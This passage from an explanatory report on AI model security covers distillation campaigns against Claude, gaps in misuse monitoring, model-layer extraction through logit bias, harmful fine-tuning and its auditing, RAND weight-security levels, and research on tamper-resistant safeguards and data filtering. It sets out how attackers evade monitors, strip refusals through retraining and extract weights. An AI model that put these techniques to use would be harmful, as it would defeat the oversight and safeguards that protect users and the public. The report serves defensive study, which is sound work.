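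One operation was a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, whose operators used AI at nearly every stage. In most of the operations, according to Anthropic, AI carried out or coordinated the work instead of just answering questions. Operations like these leave a longer record of requests than a single question does. Except for one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Either those models' safeguards deterred attackers, or Anthropic failed to detect the attackers who used the models.

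### Bans and other responses

The copiers' suppliers have prepared for account closures. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts, mix copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If it lost 196 accounts in a search, as in the stateful detection example, it would still have enough for about a hundred more searches.

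These networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, those partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic has also tightened checks on the kinds of account that copiers exploited most, such as education and start-up accounts.

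In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a reduction of around 90% to 99% in harvested data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measurement as counting "reasoning tokens", the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer. Copiers value this reasoning highly. The journalist 许 (Xu) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

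Anthropic now restricts access to the reasoning and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Since September 24, it has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

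The 90% to 99% figure may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Anthropic also introduced several measures within a short period, so it is unclear how much monitoring contributed. The measures required some developers to update their software, and a few honest customers now pay for requests that Anthropic wrongly blocks. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of copiers' traffic. It admits that doing nothing would be easier, since copiers are paying customers.

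EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training, isolated test environments and safeguards that block requests. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who get around the safeguards may lose access.

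### Where monitoring fails

An attacker who practises on a downloaded model, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did, leaves the company much less to detect, because the company has no record of the failed attempts. The attacker can also send each finished jailbreak from a different account.

Someone who gets a working jailbreak from another user may need only one request. A filter might still stop that request, but there is no pattern to find unless many people send the same jailbreak. An attacker can also spread attempts over several months. If a company deletes its records after 30 days, it can't connect this month's attempts with those from two months ago.

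In a prompt injection, the attacker may not have an account. The suspicious activity comes from the victim's account, because the victim's assistant has read a poisoned email, so an alarm flags the victim instead of the attacker. The company can search other customers' traffic for the same hidden text, which works if the attacker sent it to thousands of people but not if they wrote it for one target.

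Monitoring can't cover a private copy of a model either, or a model that a competitor has trained on Claude's answers. Once such a model exists, Anthropic can't see how people use it.

### What companies keep, and who reads it

Monitoring requires a provider to keep some information about every user to find a few attackers. Many businesses object to this, particularly those that handle medical or financial records. Some have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's replies after processing them. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that OpenAI can still scan these customers' traffic automatically, one session at a time. Someone who develops malware over several conversations could escape such a scan.

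In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep conversations with its Mythos-class models, and with future models of similar ability, for 30 days. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and each review goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. The policy has still worried some businesses with sensitive data.

In August, OpenAI began previewing Private Safety Processing with selected customers. An automated system compares related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing its staff the text. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the system looks for repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, and misuse that becomes clear only over a series of requests. The text can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with a key the customer controls.

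Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In his view, Anthropic wants to keep enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but expects its alerts to be hard to verify.

OpenAI's approach works well when the customer is a bank with one dishonest employee, because the bank can look up the conversations and has a strong incentive to do so. It works less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI may ask that customer for an explanation, but it can't read the conversations unless the customer agrees, so it has to decide whether to close the account based on a signal that may be a false alarm. Anthropic has the text, so it can more reliably tell a virologist from someone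 posing as one, but its reviewers may have to read many innocent people's conversations to do it. That loss of privacy seems justified for models that could help someone cause mass casualties, but much harder to justify for a model that mostly summarises invoices.

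## What does access control achieve, and what follows if it fails?

Access control determines which kind of attacker a company's other defences face. If the company keeps the weights private, withholds output scores and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can only send text and read replies, and every request passes through the company's filters and monitors. When a control fails, the harm depends on what the attacker gained, because a company can close a stolen account within minutes but can't recall copied weights.

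| Control | What it takes away from an attacker | What the company can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and trusted-user tiers | Anonymity, cheap new accounts, and services for approved users only | Close the account |
| Rate limits | Large numbers of attempts | Block the accounts or lower the limit |
| Withheld output scores | A measure of how close each attempt came, and clues to the weights | Change the interface, and eventually replace the model |
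| Screened fine-tuning | Freedom to retrain the model | Delete the tuned model |
| Protected weights | A private copy | Nothing that affects the copy |
| Protected hardware | The chance to read the weights from a running server | Nothing that affects the copy |

### Accounts, tiers and limits

An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, but an attacker who keeps losing accounts has to pass it again for each new one. The networks that resell access to Claude replace every banned account. Replacing them would be harder if each account required a verified person or business, although criminals can still buy or steal verified accounts.

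Companies also use identity checks to decide who gets more than the ordinary service, as OpenAI does with its Daybreak tiers for security defenders. Someone repairing a web server and someone attacking it can ask the same question about a flaw in it. A filter that uses only the text must allow both requests or block both, but a company that knows who is asking can treat them differently.

Accounts in such a tier are worth stealing. When Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a limited release in April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached it the same day through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Access can leak through any organisation in a tier, or any contractor it relies on. But the group reportedly gained only the ability to use the model, and a company can withdraw that access.

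Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send. They barely affect an attack that succeeds within a dozen or so requests, but they are more useful against attacks that need millions, such as attempts to work out a model's weights from its answers.

### Output scores and model extraction

Someone who extracts a model may want a copy that performs about as well on certain tasks, or one that gives the same output on every input. The second kind requires recovering the weights or something equivalent to them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of two commercial models using ordinary customer access (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

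The layer leaks because of its shape. A language model's last step turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of internal numbers, W is a table of l × h weights, and z is the list of scores. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. Each list of 32,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of W. Once an observer has 4,096 independent lists, every further list is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of independent lists therefore equals h, the model's width, and the lists together determine W up to an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues prove that an observer can't remove this ambiguity for standard language models. W makes up about 2% of LLaMA 7B's weights.

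OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the recovered widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

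Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. They concede that knowing this layer has no immediate practical use, and they see no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of a model. But nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed commercial language model.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to the attack, which relied on output scores together with "logit bias", a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attack costs about ten times as much if a customer can't use the two together, so a company could forbid the combination. It could also replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, or add noise to the scores. Each option makes the interface less useful to honest developers, who use logit bias, for example, to keep answers in a fixed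 format.

A determined attacker can still work out the scores when the interface withholds them, as long as logit bias is available. Carlini and colleagues' best method for doing this needed 3.7 queries per token, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the interface returned the top five scores.

Rate limits help, but only if the attacker can't open many accounts. Recovering ada's layer took just under 20 million queries. At one query per second per account, that would take one account about 230 days but a thousand accounts less than six hours. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries about any one prompt. To enforce this, a company would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which would take away some of their privacy. It would also have to choose a limit unrelated to the model's width, or the limit would reveal the width.

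*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) is a later, theoretical paper on copying whole models through queries. It covers models much simpler than modern chatbots, such as the hidden Markov models in early language software, so it doesn't imply that anyone can copy a modern chatbot exactly. Copiers have had more success with distillation, as the campaigns against Claude show. Distillation needs only text, so withholding scores does little to prevent it.

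### Fine-tuning without seeing the weights

A fine-tuning service falls between white-box and black-box access. The customer changes the model, but the provider keeps the weights and can screen the training data, test the tuned model before releasing it, and filter requests afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model faces none of these checks.

Customers need very little data to do damage. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten training examples, none openly harmful, were enough to make a model answer dangerous questions. Screening examples one at a time also has a basic weakness. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can misuse a service with examples and requests that are each harmless on their own. The attacks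 got past OpenAI's safeguards and a stricter monitor the researchers built, but they only obtained answers to multiple-choice questions, which reveal much less than written instructions.

Egler and colleagues therefore examine the whole training job. They give an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training data and to the model before and after tuning. The agent reads examples, generates a hypothesis about what they might teach, queries both models and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider rejects or reviews jobs above a chosen score.

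In tests, the agent audited eight tampered models and five harmless ones 20 times each. Basic screening of the training data had missed all eight attacks. The table shows how many tampered models the agent caught with different tools.

| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard safety test of the tuned model | 0.6% | 19.4% |
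| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The training data, questions to both models, and a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The standard test did badly because many tampered models behave normally until someone asks in a particular way. An agent that has read the training data can often work out how to ask.

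The 56.2% figure is fragile because it allows a 1% false alarm rate. The harmless models went through only 100 audits for each set of tools, so that rate is a single mistaken audit. If the provider accepts no false alarms, the agent with all the tools catches only 6.2%. The third set of tools gives steadier results. Some of the false alarms may be partly right, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

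At these rates, staff at a service with 10,000 harmless jobs would have to investigate about 100 false alarms, which seems manageable, but more than 40% of the attacks would still get through. The attacks also came from earlier papers and were not designed to fool this agent. A provider still needs to filter requests to the tuned model, which Egler and colleagues leave for future work. Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab, which has a commercial interest in making such checks work because it sells the Tinker fine-tuning service.

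### RAND's five security levels

Fine-tuning services and rate limits matter only while the attacker doesn't have the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels. Each level is designed for a more capable attacker than the one before and includes the measures from all lower levels.

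| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
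| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that protects weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

The attackers in the fourth row can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another, since excellent software won't stop a bribed employee.

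At SL4, companies can no longer trust software alone to protect the weights. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so someone who takes over the rest of the server still can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for commercial use.

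SL4 also includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the server. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and a server sends its users 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief who took over the entire connection would need about 19 months to copy the weights. If 100 such servers share one connection, with a limit 100 times higher, the thief would need about six days. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate use.

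They disagreed even more about what the top levels require. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to give only a few dozen people access to the weights, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, and a company with every SL4 measure isn't guaranteed to withstand an SL4 attacker.

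### Where developers stand

Leading developers don't publish their RAND security levels, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. If that is right, these developers can probably stop criminals and most disloyal employees but not a leading state-backed group.

Anthropic has its own scale, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter security it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to prevent theft of the weights. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company still applies that standard to all its models. It also recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 in that recommendation, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached SL4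 itself.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements for data centres at that level, but companies still have to build data centres that meet them.

An attacker can also learn what a developer knows without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the techniques behind a model, which are harder to isolate than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

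### Costs to customers and researchers

OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning shuts out attackers who rely on it, but customers lose the service too. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, since July 2026 organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days can no longer create new ones. Existing tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base models. A developer asked in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money and computing spent on such a model would be wasted.

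OpenAI's notice doesn't explain the change. Tessl, a software company, attributes it to general models becoming good enough for most customers, and points out that OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. Customers who still need fine-tuning can use a service such as Tinker or tune an open-weight model themselves. Those who tune an open-weight model get a private copy, so OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning may lead some people to get more access to a model than they had before.

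Access control also restricts researchers. Carlini and colleagues tested those five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test. Few outsiders can check a company's defences if the company decides who may test them.

Secrecy about security has a similar drawback. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid revealing the company's current protections to attackers, and Anthropic shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the public relying on the company's word. Stronger protection for the weights also slows a developer's own staff, since SL4 sacrifices considerably more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

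### Leaks and thefts so far

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked permanently, and possibly a second. It cited Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024.

In October 2026, attackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first attack, someone used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. The journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that Fireworks initially found no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second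 Hack in Weeks*, 2026). 林 specifies that the attackers had access to unfinished model weights, though that doesn't prove they copied them.

On October 24, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators linked the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money. SL3 is supposed to stop that kind of attacker. Even customers that had protected their own systems had data and models exposed, because they had entrusted them to a supplier.

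Leading developers have had security lapses too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. There is no public evidence that either lapse exposed the weights of a leading closed model. That is only modestly reassuring, because the most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of operations by well-resourced states.

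Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from jailbreaking it, but a thief could still take its weights. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic has kept at least one model for internal use that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

### What a company can take back

Fireworks could revoke the stolen credentials, and its customers could replace exposed passwords and keys. 林 connects the breach with "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to language models. Researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found that this fraud can cost a victim up to $100,000 in a day. The losses stop when the company cuts off access, and until then the criminals' requests still pass through whatever filters and monitors the service has.

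If the attackers copied the unfinished weights, no new password, ban or filter will affect the copies. To run a copy, a thief needs enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but any dangerous knowledge in it stays just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic (2026) proposes that regulation should treat the theft of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident", in the same category as certain incidents that have already caused harm. After the weights are stolen, the only protections left are those the developer built into them.

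## What still protects a model when the attacker holds the weights?

Refusal training protects a model only weakly once an attacker holds the weights, because the attacker can undo it with further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked much better in tests, although research from October 2026 casts doubt on part of that success. Keeping the weights private is the only dependable protection so far for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

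### What disappears on a private copy

When an attacker runs a private copy of a model, the developer's filters, monitoring, usage limits and bans no longer apply. The developer also can't take back a flawed model, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It couldn't do the same if a flaw were found in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

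Developers can still publish a filter alongside the weights. Anyone can easily switch it off, but AISI considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as a starting point for companies that build products on the model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI used further training to make a private version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

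Most attackers don't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards themselves. One capable team can do it and publish the result for anyone to download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

### Training a model to resist retraining

Refusals are easy to remove partly because developers add them late. A model learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens of text. The much shorter safety training that follows changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive further training.

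The best-known attempt is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of [ average over a of H(a(θ)) + λ · U(θ) ]

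Here a(θ) is the model after simulated attack a, H is the harmful ability the attacker recovers, U is the loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In adversarial training for images, the attacker can change each colour value by at most ε. Someone retraining a private copy of the model has no such limit. The developer can only train the model against a sample of attacks, and a real attacker may retrain it for longer or in a different way.

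TAR's developers concluded that it was the first method to withstand their own tests. Xiangyu Qi and co-authors then examined how durable TAR and similar safeguards were. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises findings from Qi's team and another team that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the protected model wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. It also cites Qi's work as evidence that such tests are sensitive to the attacker's settings. A tester who chooses poor settings may therefore mistake a weak attack for a strong defence.

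This may help explain why published results differ so much. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps in tests by other teams, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

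Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far in *TamperBench*. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, an attack could score highly by producing a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to be useful.

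For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own and with two defences. The CRL defence changes how the model represents harmful requests internally.

| Version | Highest harmfulness score after an attack | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
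| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR made the worst attack somewhat less effective, but the model lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models, but none reliably withstood the attacks. Some did better against an attacker who stopped after 64 steps. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence may protect against accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but an attacker with a private copy has little reason to stop at 64 steps.

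Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The attacks worked about as well in preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. But the tests covered only defences that make a model refuse, and a model that never learned the dangerous material may be harder to turn to harmful use.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One saw all the text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their filter worked in two stages:

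1. A program looked for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether each was about dangerous biology or merely mentioned it.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught. These documents made up between 8% and 9% of the text, and many were inevitably harmless.

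The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Its questions cover topics such as virology that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training were at least ten times easier to overcome. Training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material.

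Training for 10,000 steps takes little computing power in absolute terms. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting this material would hinder an attacker.

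Filtering did not protect the models when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with a particular scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well on them when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it also impaired a model's use of the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information.

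This failure matters more if the model can search a large library and combine what it finds than if the attacker has to find the dangerous document first, because an attacker who has found it can read it themselves. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at researching it, as a human novice would be.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs precise facts that relatively few documents contain, but it can write abuse without rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. In cybersecurity, attacking a system and defending it require much the same knowledge, and it is unclear whether a filter can separate the two.

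Evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was about as good at general tasks but had trained on twice as much biology data. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology. This may show only that halving the data is not enough, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

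### A challenge to the filtering result

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the filtered models' resistance may have depended on how their weights happened to be arranged. Two different sets of weights can perform the same calculation, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 give the same product, so both versions of the model answer every prompt identically. However, one version may learn faster than the other. An attacker can convert a model from one form to another with little compute and no training data.

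They tried this on O'Brien's own models, with 293 training steps on WMDP-Bio questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in a faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a slower-learning form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions under the faster form of the attack. Under the slower form, the unfiltered model did no better on held-out questions than the filtered model did as released, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text.

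Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once the form of the weights is taken into account. These results don't support a conclusion that strong. They ran each test three times, for 293 steps rather than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used, and the filtered model was still 6 points behind on held-out questions. They also compared the filtered model's faster form with the unfiltered model's ordinary form, although an attacker could look for a faster form of either.

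Their mathematical argument is firmer. Suppose that a model multiplies its input x, which is either −1 or 1, by a single weight a, and that the harmful task is to return x. With a = 0, the model always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about the task. Its error is

½(a − 1)²

The slope of this error at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1. That single step takes the model from no knowledge of the task to performing it perfectly.

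Proving that a model contains no dangerous information doesn't guarantee that it will resist retraining. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still be useful, but their result means that developers should test filtered models in the form that learns fastest, because an informed attacker would use that form.

### Estimating the worst case before release

Since no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can ask how dangerous the model would be without any. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training systems and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make private versions of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

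OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both. In biology, the retrained model beat o3, a hosted model below the High level, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

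Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated the danger, because they had limited specialised training data, used simple tools and didn't try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with existing models also has a weakness, which is that small increases add up. If developers are allowed to release models that score 3% higher than the best open one, ten releases in a row can raise the score by about a third, although no single release looks important. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level.

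Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote in their 2026 survey that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommended that developers simulate malicious retraining before they release a model openly. Their framework has some authority because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases leading open-weight models. Following it is voluntary, though, and outsiders can judge its effect only if developers publish their results.

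### Releasing later, or not at all

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to these estimates. A developer can release a green-zone model in full, because the risk is acceptable even after malicious retraining. A yellow-zone model should have a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model should stay unreleased until the developer has reassessed it. Tse and colleagues want stricter limits than for hosted models, whose developers can still rely on filters and bans.

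Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Axios reported that Thinking Machines Lab planned to hold back the weights of Inkling-Small, a smaller version of Inkling, until it had tested them. Until the weights are published, the developer can still change the model or cancel the release. A staged release also gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare, but it gives no further protection once the weights are public.

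A developer could also release a less capable version of its model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can, a developer could publish the model without those capabilities. Tse and colleagues cite an early version, in which researchers confined chosen abilities during training to separate modules that they could leave out of the release. So far, this has worked only in small models.

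Other proposals would let people hold a model but not run it freely, which might involve encrypting the weights or tying them to particular hardware. Casper and colleagues report that current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. Users also couldn't run a protected model independently, so it would lose much of what people value in open weights.

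### What removed knowledge costs a hosted model

By the inclusion argument, a defence that still works when the attacker has a private copy of the model should also help a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering training data for hosted models too, since some jailbreaks will always get past the input and output checks. Filtering would also reduce the harm if someone stole the weights.

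Leaving knowledge out of a model protects only against attackers who want that knowledge. Someone hijacking an email assistant, for example, wants it to forward a message, and no developer would remove that ability.

Honest users also lose whatever the developer removes. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology as someone planning an attack. A developer can exempt that researcher from a filter on a hosted model, but an exemption can't supply knowledge that was left out of the training data. Filtering didn't lower the *Deep Ignorance* models' scores on unrelated subjects, but this doesn't show how useful they would be to a virologist. They also performed much worse than other models of their size and weren't trained as chatbots.

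O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reduce this drawback. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a company could connect it to a library of sensitive papers that only trusted users could access. This ability weakens filtering when an attacker runs a private copy, but here it would help them use the model for sensitive work. A stolen copy of the weights would not include the library. The company would need reliable identity checks, however, and reading a few papers may not give a model the understanding it would have gained by training on thousands.

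### The dispute over open weights

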